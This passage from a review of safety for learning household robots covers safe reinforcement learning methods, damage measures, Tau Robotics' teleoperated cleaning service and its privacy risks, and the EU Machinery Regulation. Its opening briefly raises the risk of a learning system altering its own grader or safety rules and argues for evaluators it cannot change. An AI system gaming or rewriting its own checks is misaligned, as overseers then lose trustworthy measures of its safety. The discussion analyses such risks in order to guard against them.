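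At L2, L4 and L5, a system could change its own grader, so Zhou and colleagues want an independent evaluator that the robot can't alter. They also want safety rules that it can't alter. In FIND, the VLM never changes, but it isn't an independent evaluator because the robot trains on its grades. The attempts that people judged separately are much closer to an independent evaluation.

An independent test also loses its value if developers use it too often. If they test 20 versions of a policy on 20 attempts each, and every version has a true success rate of 70%, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will score 85% or more. They might release that version as an improvement when its high score was only luck. Zhou and colleagues recommend fresh tests or a statistical correction for repeated use, and treat permission to operate the updated robot as a separate decision.

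None of the systems in their survey has been shown to revise its own learning procedure so that each revision makes later learning more effective. To test for this, researchers would have to start the old and new procedures from the same robot, with the same experience and budget, and compare how much each one improved it. On real hardware, that means repeating months of practice, including the dropped objects and rescues.

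## Limiting harm during trial and error: SafeExplorer

A robot can hurt someone while learning a skill, even if it performs that skill safely afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives rewards, and it learns what to avoid partly from attempts that go badly. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) used a standard method called PPO to train a simulated Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot, to walk at a requested speed. Without any protection, it fell 17,458 times in the equivalent of 44 hours of walking, or about once every nine seconds.

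Engineers have three main ways to reduce such harm. They can limit the harm a policy may cause on average, put a safety filter between the policy and the motors, or let a second controller take over when the robot gets close to danger.

### A limit on average harm

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which measures harm, and a limit on that cost. The aim, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is to find the policy π that

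maximises R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

R(π) is the expected total reward of an attempt, d is the limit, and C(π) is the expected total cost:

C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …]

where cₜ is the cost at time t and E means the average over many attempts.

Because the limit applies to an average, it permits harm that is rare enough. If each harmful event has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01, the policy may cause an average of 10 harmful events in 1,000 attempts. A household robot that does 20 tasks a day could average 73 a year without exceeding its limit. The limit also makes different harms interchangeable. If a broken cup has a cost of 1 and a broken finger has a cost of 100, then in 10,000 attempts the same policy could break either 100 cups or one finger.

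Many methods of this kind meet the limit only at the end of training, and some don't meet it even then. Daneshmand and colleagues tested two standard methods with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. Both met it on HalfCheetah, a simple simulated robot that moves in a vertical plane. On the Go1, one of them, CPO, ended training at 0.96 falls per attempt, about 19 times the limit. The robot fell 37,364 times in total with CPO, more than twice as often as it did with PPO and no protection.

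### Slowing down near a person

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors, and changes or blocks movements that it predicts will lead to harm. A failure detector like SAFE only raises an alarm. One common type of filter uses a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only movements for which

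dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and γ sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. When h is large, the robot can move towards danger quite fast. When h reaches zero, it can't go any closer.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from people. If D is its distance from someone standing still, then h = D − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h shrinks at the same speed, so the rule becomes

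v ≤ γ(D − 0.5)

The table shows the result for γ = 1 per second when the policy asks for 0.8 metres per second.

| Distance from the person | Highest speed allowed | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | Continues at 0.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | Slows to 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | Slows to 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Stops |

If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks at v + 1, and the limit becomes v ≤ (D − 0.5) − 1. At a distance of 1 metre, the limit is −0.5 metres per second, so the robot has to back away at at least that speed. If there is a wall behind it, no movement satisfies the rule.

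The filter also has to start braking early enough to leave the robot room to stop, and a robot with a damaged leg needs more room. But stopping hard can also cause harm. Tsai and colleagues describe a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22 degrees and spilling it. When the controller took the liquid into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. A robot would therefore have to distinguish a cup of hot tea from an empty one and start braking earlier when carrying the tea.

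In practice, choosing the right h may be harder than enforcing it. Tsai and colleagues also discuss CORE, a system that uses camera images to work out which areas a four-legged robot should avoid. In 30 trials, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

### When a second controller takes over

A recovery controller takes over for more than one command and returns the robot to a safe position. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this approach on HalfCheetah, the Go1 and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They first trained a separate controller to help each robot regain its balance from awkward starting positions, then kept that controller fixed.

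The recovery controller steps in when the robot leaves a safe region around its normal standing pose. For the Go1, the distance from that pose is

D = √((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

where z is the height of the body in metres, and roll and pitch are its sideways and forward tilt in radians. The controller takes over when D exceeds a set radius, which grows from 0.05 to 0.20 during training. If the body is at its normal height, this means a tilt of about 3 degrees at first and 11 degrees by the end. A tilt counts as a fall only above 60 degrees, so the controller usually has time to act.

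These interventions distort what the policy learns. PPO raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected, which makes sense only if the policy chose those actions. Suppose the policy selects an action that would lean the robot further forward, but the recovery controller plants a leg and prevents a fall. If the training data pair the policy's action with the good outcome, the policy learns to lean further.

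The usual correction weights each recorded action by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the controller that chose it. But this recovery controller always makes the same movement in the same situation, so it has no probability distribution from which to calculate the divisor.

SafeExplorer instead leaves the recovery controller's actions out of the sum that updates the policy:

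gradient = E[G × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The sum Σ covers only the moments when the policy was in control. Each term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the network that would make action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ, and G is the total reward for the attempt, including the recovery. The recovery controller's actions can be left out of the sum because, although they and the physics also affect the probability of an attempt, changing the policy's parameters doesn't change what the controller does in a given situation or how the physics works. If the policy leans too far and then earns nothing while the controller rescues the robot, G falls and the policy learns to lean less.

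With this correction, the policy learns nothing directly from the rescues. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also train it to imitate the recovery controller, but only in rescues that succeeded. This mattered most for Ant, whose recovery controller failed in 8.7% of interventions. With selective imitation, Ant reached the target performance in all ten training runs, while no version without it did so in more than two.

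### How many falls does SafeExplorer prevent?

The table shows the average number of falls per training run. The last column includes falls from training the recovery controller.

| Simulated robot | PPO alone | SafeExplorer | Training the recovery controller | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 2 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

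SafeExplorer's policies also performed at least as well as PPO's. Excluding the falls in the fourth column, the reductions would be 255-fold, 43-fold and 21-fold. The fairer comparison depends on where those earlier falls happen. A manufacturer could train one recovery controller in a simulator and copy it to thousands of robots. Only the falls in people's homes would then matter. But the Go1 still fell 830 times, or about once every three minutes, which no household would accept.

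At the end of training, the Go1 still depended on its recovery controller, which was controlling the robot about 5% of the time. When the researchers switched it off, the robot fell in 39% of test runs lasting at most ten seconds. They treat the controller as a permanent part of the robot, so a fault in it would still be dangerous after training.

A poor recovery controller can be worse than none. The researchers compared three controllers on a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, by how often each rescued the robot from states that almost always led to a fall.

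| Recovery controller | Falls during training |
|---|---|
| None | 37,954 |
| Rescues 97% | 9,634 |
| Rescues 72% | 120,080 |
| Rescues 58% | 115,608 |

The weaker controllers probably did so much damage because they took over every time the robot left a small safe region, including many times when it would have stayed up by itself. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a controller's rescue rate before training begins.

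People also have to design the safe region by hand and can get it wrong. In early tests on Walker2D, 61% of falls happened in attempts where the recovery controller never activated, because the robot could sink straight down without leaving the region. The Go1's formula seems to allow this too. The robot counts as fallen when its body drops to 0.22 metres, which is only 0.08 below the standing height and well inside the region's final radius of 0.20. The formula also doesn't account for people, so a robot standing upright on a child's hand would be at the centre of its safe region.

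All these tests took place in simulation, but engineers have used simpler recovery routines on real robot arms. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes routines built from a single recorded demonstration. When the robot's hand strayed more than 2 cm from the recorded path, the software steered it back to a point further along the path. When the hand got stuck near its target, the software moved it to a safe point and replayed part of the recording. After eight minutes of practice, the arm plugged in a USB connector in all 50 test attempts without these interventions. People still had to label its successes during training. The recorded path avoids only the obstacles that were there during the demonstration, so in a kitchen the software could steer the arm into a person's hand.

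### What a safety guarantee assumes

SafeExplorer reduces falls but doesn't guarantee any particular limit on them. Vignola and colleagues' method, SBSRL, does come with a guarantee. It samples many models of how the robot and its surroundings might respond to commands. If the robot doesn't know how slippery the floor is, for example, some models have a slippery floor and others a rough one. The robot tries a new policy only if the policy's expected cost is below the limit by a margin in every model. It must also choose policies from which it can learn enough about its surroundings, and the resulting data rule out some possibilities.

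Vignola and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the robot tries will respect the limit d on expected cost. If δ and d are both 0.01, there is at least a 98% chance that no policy will average more than 0.01 harmful events per attempt. The guarantee still permits an average of ten harmful events per 1,000 attempts, and it sets no limit in the remaining 2% of cases.

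The proof also rests on assumptions that are hard to meet in a home.

| Assumption | How a home can break it |
|---|---|
| Disturbances are random, independent and follow a bell curve of fixed width | A toddler runs in and hangs on to the robot's arm |
| Engineers know how wrong their first model could be | Nobody has measured how the robot behaves on every rug or with every saucepan |
| At least one policy is safe in every plausible first model | Even standing still can be unsafe for a robot holding hot soup |
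| The robot and its surroundings respond in the same way throughout | Gripper pads wear down and people move the furniture |
| Every attempt starts from the same range of conditions | Somebody has to reset the kitchen each time |

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are difficult in practice. The number of models the proof requires also grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot's state. If each extra quantity multiplied the number of models by ten, a robot described by 12 quantities would need 100 million times as many models as one described by 4. The researchers found that far fewer models work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

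The approach was also tested on a remote-controlled car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. Starting from recorded driving data, the car stayed within its cost limit while it learned. A version that relied on the average of its predictions had higher costs. The car used a group of neural networks instead of the mathematical models in the proof, so the test supports the general idea more than the guarantee.

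*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines a cost limit with a recovery controller. The robot follows its new policy until the cost so far, plus a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come, would reach the limit. It then switches to a cautious policy. Ignoring the discount on later costs, a robot with a limit of 0.10 and a cost so far of 0.04 could take an action with a predicted further cost of 0.05, but not 0.07. Engineers don't have to define a safe region around a standing pose, but they do need a cautious policy that they already know to be safe.

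### Who decides what counts as harm?

All these methods depend on a person's choice of what to measure. For example, a limit on harm cannot protect a cat if harm to cats isn't measured.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, offer a broad measure of damage for simulated household tasks. Each object starts with a health score of 100, as does the robot, and loses points through force, extreme temperatures or contact with liquid. The loss from force at each moment is

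damage = Λ × max(αF₁ + βF₂ − threshold, 0)

F₁ is the force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a collision, and F₂ is the force perpendicular to that direction, as when a gripper squeezes something that cannot move. The weights α and β set how much each kind of force counts, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up. Suppose an egg has a threshold of 5 newtons, a Λ of 10, and α and β of 1. A squeeze of 4 newtons does no damage, while one of 8 newtons does 30 points of damage at every simulation step.

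Balaji and colleagues used this measure to test NVIDIA's GR00T without any extra training for the tasks.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |

The gap is large, but its exact size depends on thresholds set by hand. None of the 32 tasks measures harm to people, so a robot that dropped a plate to avoid hitting a child would lose points for the plate and get no credit for protecting the child.

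People who share a home may also disagree about what the robot should protect. Tsai and colleagues argue that instructions from different sources should carry different authority, so a homeowner's ban on entering a room should outrank a guest's request to fetch something from it. Writing rules in words, as in AutoRT's constitution, leaves open who may change them. Tsai and colleagues propose giving a VLA the task and the safety requirements as separate inputs, with a check outside the model on who may alter the requirements. They haven't built such a system.

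The people most at risk often have no say in a robot's safety limits, because a toddler can't set them and a visitor may not know they exist. It would make sense for manufacturers and regulators to set limits on injury that nobody in the home can loosen, and to let owners decide how much risk they will accept to their own belongings, such as plates.

### Why not learn only in simulation?

Simulated practice avoids much of this problem. A simulated robot can fall 37,600 times without hurting anyone, and engineers can replay a dangerous moment as often as they like. They can also penalise damage directly. When Balaji and colleagues did this, the rate at which a robot safely moved a cup of water rose from 20% to 100%.

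Some of this safety carries over to real robots. Balaji and colleagues trained policies in simulation to put a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile objects and to pour water near a laptop, then ran them on a real arm. Policies trained on demonstrations without damage feedback had unsafe outcomes in 75% of 20 attempts. Policies trained only on demonstrations with little or no damage had unsafe outcomes in 15% and completed slightly more of the tasks.

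This is good evidence that simulated practice can make a real robot safer, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe. Three of the 20 attempts (15%) had unsafe outcomes, and with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 physical attempts with no harmful events. Simulated attempts can't replace these, because any error in the simulator affects every simulated attempt.

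A simulator can also contain information that a real robot lacks. The arm in this experiment received the positions of objects as numbers, so the test didn't show whether it could find them with a camera. Simulators can track the temperature of a glass, but a robot that relies on ordinary cameras may not be able to tell a hot glass from a cold one, and could hand the hot one to a child.

Tsai and colleagues suggest using simulation to search for dangerous situations, then recreating them in a physical test home. The tests can use water instead of hot coffee and a padded moving obstacle instead of a person.

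## Recording inside people's homes: Tau Robotics' cleaning service

Recordings of robots working in many different homes are valuable because a test home is only one home, and simulators still struggle to reproduce the physics of grasping real objects. Robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to an estimate by the head of the data company Micro1 in PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, collects its own data by sending humanoid robots to clean people's homes.

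### A cleaner with a remote operator

Tau launched the service in late July 2026, by invitation only. A robot cost $30 an hour, while a human cleaner in the city charges about $85 on average, according to the Greek news site Newsit. The pilot was open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. But Tau had only eight robots at the time and used most of them for development, its chief executive, Alex Koch, said in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Tau cleaned more than 50 homes in about a month, according to Min (2026), in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*.

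The service has grown since then. By November, Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and charged $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a reporter's test of the service for MIT Technology Review. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that by December, Tau's website also listed Los Angeles, and customers could book up to three hours.

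A trained person operates each robot from Tau's building while software handles balance and motor control. The operator decides when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over. In August, Koch said people still mostly directed where the robot vacuumed. By November, according to his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl, it could vacuum and mop without help. To make a bed or fold laundry, the robot copies the operator's movements, which sensors track.

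On the MIT Technology Review reporter's first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. A second visit went better, but the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping, even with a person looking through its cameras.

Tau's fee of $30 an hour is probably too low to make a profit, because it has to cover the operator's time, the trip by minivan and a robot that costs $50,000 to make. Customers must also let Tau record footage in their homes. Tau writes in its privacy policy that this recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", as quoted in The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026).

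### One recording, from the counter to the model

Suppose the robot is recording as it wipes a kitchen counter. A hospital bill is lying on the counter, and a four-year-old from next door walks past. The table shows what happens to the recording at each stage. The middle column is based mainly on Tau's terms and privacy policy, as KTVU, PYMNTS and The Gadgeteer describe them. The last column lists what could go wrong.

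| Stage | Who can see the footage | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Nobody yet, unless someone has broken into the robot's computer | The live view |
| Operator | One operator, plus supervisors and support staff if there is a complaint or a problem | Whatever the operator remembers or photographs |
| Storage | Engineers, and contractors that help store and process data | Entire visits, including the layout of the rooms |
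| Labelling | An outside company with view-only access | Screenshots |
| Trained model | Nobody sees the footage itself | Possibly fragments of scenes, if the model generates video |

The robot records the whole visit with cameras on its head and both wrists, and it also collects depth data. The wrist cameras pass close above counters, so they may well capture the text of a bill left there. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned CBS News about receipts and bills in particular. Tau has disabled the microphones, so the robot doesn't record conversations.

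Tau sends the live feed only to operator stations in its own building, and it checks its operators' backgrounds. Keeping operators on site is a safeguard because supervisors can monitor them much more easily there than if they worked from home.

Stored footage has weaker protection. Staff can open it from outside the building, and Tau keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. The terms also give Tau a perpetual licence to the footage that continues after the customer closes their account. The longer Tau keeps a recording, the more likely it is that someone will steal it or a court will demand it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a similar warning about subpoenas, search warrants and intruders for NEO, 1X's home robot.

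Koch told CBS News that Tau has "full control" over its data because it built the cameras, networking and computers itself. But Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, makes the robots' bodies. In the week Tau launched its service, the US Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids because of unpatched security flaws, according to PYMNTS. Tau can keep using the robots it already has. Tau's computers may stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in Unitree's software from reaching the video, but not necessarily from moving the robot's arms and legs.

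### What happened to iRobot's pictures

People often label footage by hand before it is used for training, for example marking which object is a cup or when the wiping starts. These workers can see inside strangers' homes in detail, and at least once some of them shared what they saw.

In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures inside homes. iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, whose contract workers in Venezuela posted some of them in online groups, including on Facebook. MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of the images and reported on them in December 2022. One showed a young woman sitting on a toilet and another a child lying on a hallway floor. iRobot said the images came from development robots it had never sold, and that the people who used them had agreed in writing to send it video. Some testers later told the magazine they hadn't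 realised people would look at the images.

People with permission to view the pictures leaked them, and nobody had to hack a robot. Each company had passed the pictures on for an ordinary business reason. Tau's view-only rule makes it harder to copy whole recordings, but a worker can still take a screenshot or photograph the screen. Blurring the bill and the child's face before anyone labelled the footage would do more to limit the damage. Tau doesn't blur faces, and it writes in its privacy policy that there is "no separate, sanitized copy" of the footage.

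### Why deletion may come too late

A customer who remembers the bill after the visit can ask Tau to delete the recording. Tau will then stop using the recording, but it acknowledges that it can't "un-train" a model that has already learned from that recording.

To see why, consider how the recording becomes training data. The robot logs its joint positions, forces and balance alongside the video and the operator's commands, and Tau uses all of this to train VLAs, according to Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, a page by one of the company's investors. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters θ to bring its movements closer to the operator's:

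θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

L measures how far the model's movement was from the operator's, ∇L is how L changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Training repeats this step many thousands of times with different recordings. Each step starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier recordings, so without the kitchen recording, every later step would have been slightly different. Engineers can't simply subtract its effect at the end, and deleting the video file doesn't change θ.

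The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which is also how a company would remove contaminated training data. Retraining a large model is expensive, but engineers can reduce the cost by planning ahead. For example, they might divide the recordings into 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine the models' outputs, so that deleting one recording requires retraining only one model. Each model would then learn from only a twentieth of the data, though, and would usually perform worse.

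Whatever a vision-language-action (VLA) model retains from its training data may be harmless, because the model outputs movements and can't directly show anyone a household bill it was trained on. However, Pebblebed also lists world models among Tau's research areas. These can predict what a robot's cameras will see next, and some do so by generating video. Researchers have recovered near-copies of training images from image generators, mostly of images that appeared many times in the training data, as a hallway would if a robot crossed it every week.

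### The people who did not book the robot

The customer agrees to Tau's terms, but the four-year-old cannot meaningfully consent, and her parents may not know that the robot is there. A visiting friend or a neighbour who meets the robot on the stairs has not agreed to the terms either. The unblurred faces of all these people go into the training data.

Tau promises not to run facial recognition on the footage or match faces across visits. This protects visitors from being tracked, but it also makes footage of them harder to find. A neighbour who wanted footage of herself deleted would probably need to know which flat the robot cleaned and when. The deletion process KTVU describes is for customers, so she might have to ask the customer who booked the cleaning.

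*Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), recommends that people who share a space with an autonomous robot be able to make informed decisions about their privacy. A guest can't tell from seeing a robot in the kitchen that somebody in another building is watching, or that the company may keep the video permanently. A notice at the front door would at least let guests stay away, but a child who lives in the home doesn't have that choice.

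The robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can further reduce everyone's exposure to the cameras by marking other rooms, areas or objects as off-limits. But these limits depend on the operator following them, and a camera may still capture a room through an open door. Some people also want the robot mainly for the most private rooms. The customer Min interviewed was looking forward to not having to clean her toilet, which means letting the cameras into the bathroom.

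### Falls, pinched fingers and a robot that lies down

The remote operator is a stranger who can see inside the home, but is also the person best placed to prevent an injury. Goldberg told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall over, and may hit someone as they thrash about trying to get up. A robot could also pinch a person who tries to lift it. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said.

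Tau's robot is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Newsit, which makes it about as tall as a nine-year-old and somewhat heavier. If it fell over without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second. Most adults hit by the falling robot would be bruised at worst, but it could seriously injure a baby on the floor.

Koch replied that operators watch the robots to keep them and people from getting too close to each other. If something goes wrong, the operator can switch the robot to a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor and essentially shuts down. This is much safer than cutting the power to a standing humanoid, but it requires a clear patch of floor and can't help once the robot is falling.

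Safety mode also depends on the operator noticing the danger and on the command getting through. Weinzierl blamed the stalls during the MIT Technology Review reporter's first visit on heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The robot would need to handle such an interruption safely by itself, because a child could run up to it at that moment. Even with a good connection, there is a delay. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the operator takes 0.8 seconds to react, a robot walking at half a metre per second covers half a metre before it begins to respond. (These numbers are invented.)

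Some of Tau's privacy measures make the operator's job harder. With the microphones off, the operator can't hear somebody behind the robot shout "stop". Tau requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, and anyone present can end the visit, so the adult serves as a second safeguard. Parents would be wise to stay near the robot if their child is in the room, even if they booked the cleaner so they could rest.

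### Three ways to divide the watching

1X sells NEO to households for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month. According to Market Business News, owners can schedule a remote expert for chores that NEO can't yet do. TechSpot's *The first consumer humanoid robot is here* points out that this person can see into the home. PC Gamer's *I have no mouth, and I must clean* notes that the sessions are used to train the robot. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said that operators could connect only with the owner's approval, that owners could set no-go areas, and that software could blur people in the operator's view.

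These controls give the owner more say than Tau's customers have, but again the owner gives approval, not the guests. NEO also answers questions, so it presumably has to listen, unlike Tau's robot. Merritt (2026) describes NEO's soft body and slow movements, which should make collisions less harmful whether or not anyone is watching.

Another San Francisco start-up, Gatsby, says that its cleaning robots have no live operator at all. It charges $150 a visit.

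| Robot | Who watches remotely | Who can intervene | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | One operator throughout the visit | The operator, or an adult in the home | A stranger sees the home for the whole visit |
| NEO | An expert during booked sessions | The expert during those sessions, otherwise only people in the home | Strangers see the home live only at agreed times |
| Gatsby | Nobody live | Only people in the home | No live viewer, though the robot may still record |

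Koch expects to phase out Tau's operators around 2028 or 2029. The robots would then need failure detectors and safety filters good enough to replace a person's judgement. Removing the operators would end only the live viewing, so households might gain less privacy than they expect. If Tau continued to store and label footage, its engineers and contractors could still see private details such as a hospital bill. Processing the video on the robot and then erasing it would protect households much better, but Tau would lose the data that its cleaning service is meant to collect.

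One compromise would be to connect an operator only when the robot's failure detector raises an alarm. A robot with a 90% success rate and a detector about as good as SAFE would call an operator about 120 times in 1,000 tasks, so strangers would see into the home during only 12% of tasks. But no operator would see the 25 failures that the detector missed. The added privacy seems worth that risk when the robot is handling towels, but a robot carrying a knife or working near a small child should probably have an operator connected from the start.

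### What the law adds

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. Under the settlement, Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Deleting a whole model avoids the problem of removing a single recording's influence from it. Tau is much more open than Ring was about what it records and why, so a similar case against Tau would be harder to make unless it broke its own promises.

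California's privacy law gives residents the right to have their data deleted, but it mainly applies to companies that have yearly revenue above about $26 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. A couple of hundred cleanings at $100 or less would bring in around $20,000, and Tau says it doesn't sell customers' data. Its offer to delete footage is therefore probably voluntary for now, although the FTC could treat breaking that promise as deception.

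A similar service in the European Union would face stricter rules. The General Data Protection Regulation exempts people who record for purely personal or household purposes, but not a company that trains its models on the footage. The company would need a legal basis for using the data of everyone identifiable in the video, including guests, and would have to tell them it was using their data. Guests could also ask the company themselves to erase their data. In 2024, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that a regulator may order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

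China's industry ministry released draft rules on humanoid robots for consultation in December 2026, so they are not yet binding. Privacy law does little about physical harms such as a fall or a pinched finger, which are matters for product-safety law.

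## Machines that change after sale: the EU Machinery Regulation

Product-safety law deals mostly with the moment of sale. The manufacturer assesses the risks, declares that the machine meets the requirements and puts a CE mark on it. A robot that learns in a home may behave differently a year later but still carry the same CE mark. The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include many robots that learn on the job.

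### When the rules start, and for which robots

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Shops may keep selling robots that manufacturers lawfully placed on the market before that date.

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed most of the Act's direct requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will cover areas including human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

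The January 2027 date did not change, so the regulation may apply for about 18 months without these additions. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, says the change came late and had long been contentious. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

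The regulation may not cover household robots. It excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi falls under the radio rules. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that a humanoid strong enough to carry a full saucepan downstairs does. A robot that a cleaning company operates is more likely to count as machinery. An excluded robot would still have to meet general product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to consider learning functions but sets no specific limits on them.

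### Limits on a robot that learns

Suppose that the regulation does cover a household robot. If the robot has self-evolving behaviour and works with some autonomy, its control system must meet three special requirements:

- The robot must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
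- People must be able to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe.

The manufacturer defines the robot's task and movement space, and the regulation doesn't specify how narrow the definition has to be. The task could be as narrow as "folds towels at a table", which would rule out most unexpected behaviour, or as broad as "does housework", which would rule out hardly any. But a broad definition makes more work for the manufacturer, whose risk assessment before sale must include foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour. For a robot meant to learn any household task, that assessment would have to consider knives, stairs and toddlers.

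The recording duty covers only the safety systems, so if the policy swings the robot's elbow into someone's face and no safety system reacts, there may be little to record. The data serve only to show a national authority that the robot complies with the rules, so the family of an injured child couldn't use this provision to demand the data.

Other rules apply to all machines. The robot must keep evidence of changes to its software, and a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. Taken literally, this would forbid much of the trial and error by which robots learn to walk. A manufacturer could argue that a fall in an empty, closed room is allowed because it endangers nobody, and the regulation defines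 a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health.

### When an outside body has to check

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. The main exception for robots is that a notified body must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for this purpose. A safety function reduces a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. For example, a program might stop a robot's arm when its camera shows a child nearby.

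The notified body assesses only the learned safety function, not the whole robot. A company could therefore change its robot's policy every night without outside assessment, as long as fixed limits on speed and force provide all the protection. This gives manufacturers a good reason to put those limits in a safety filter separate from the policy, and a fixed filter is also easier to test. But nobody outside the company has to check how the policy decides, for example, whether to hand a child a cup of hot tea.

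The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. A person detector that retrains itself in the home clearly qualifies. A failure detector like SAFE is harder to classify if engineers train it once and freeze it, because it has learned but no longer changes. If they retrain it every month and send out a new version, it changes after sale, but not by itself. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, one of the groups drafting the EU's official guide to the regulation is working on AI in safety functions.

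### What counts as a substantial modification

A change made after sale can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". It has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either a new guard or protective device that makes it necessary to alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

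A person or company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the assessment. Owners who modify their robots for their own use, outside work, are exempt. The definition is an improvement because, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the old directive offered little guidance on which changes required a new CE mark.

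The definition of a substantial modification suits a factory press better than a learning robot. Someone who makes a press run faster may have to add a light curtain and connect it to the controls, which meets the third condition. A robot that learns to grip harder may be more dangerous without needing a new guard. An update that the manufacturer planned can never be a substantial modification, however much it increases the risk.

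### A new policy every night

Suppose the household robot practises during the day and receives a new policy every night. The manufacturer planned these updates, so they probably don't count as substantial modifications. The limits on task and movement space still apply. If the manufacturer learns that an update has made the robot unsafe, it has to correct or recall the robot.

The main doubt is what the manufacturer has to foresee. It certainly foresaw that the policy would change, but it may not have foreseen that the robot would learn to save time by carrying two pans at once, one of them above a toddler's head. If foreseeing the update process is enough, the company could avoid ever needing a new assessment by planning for updates, but if it has to foresee each new behaviour, almost any useful learning could count as unplanned. The duty to assess the "intended evolution" of behaviour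 suggests something in between, in which the company has to foresee the kinds of behaviour that could emerge and their hazards.

It is also unclear who is responsible when the robot trains the new policy on its own computer. The regulation places the duties for a substantial modification on the "natural or legal person" who carries it out, and a robot is neither. The manufacturer seems the obvious candidate because it designed the training, but the owner may have chosen what the robot practised.

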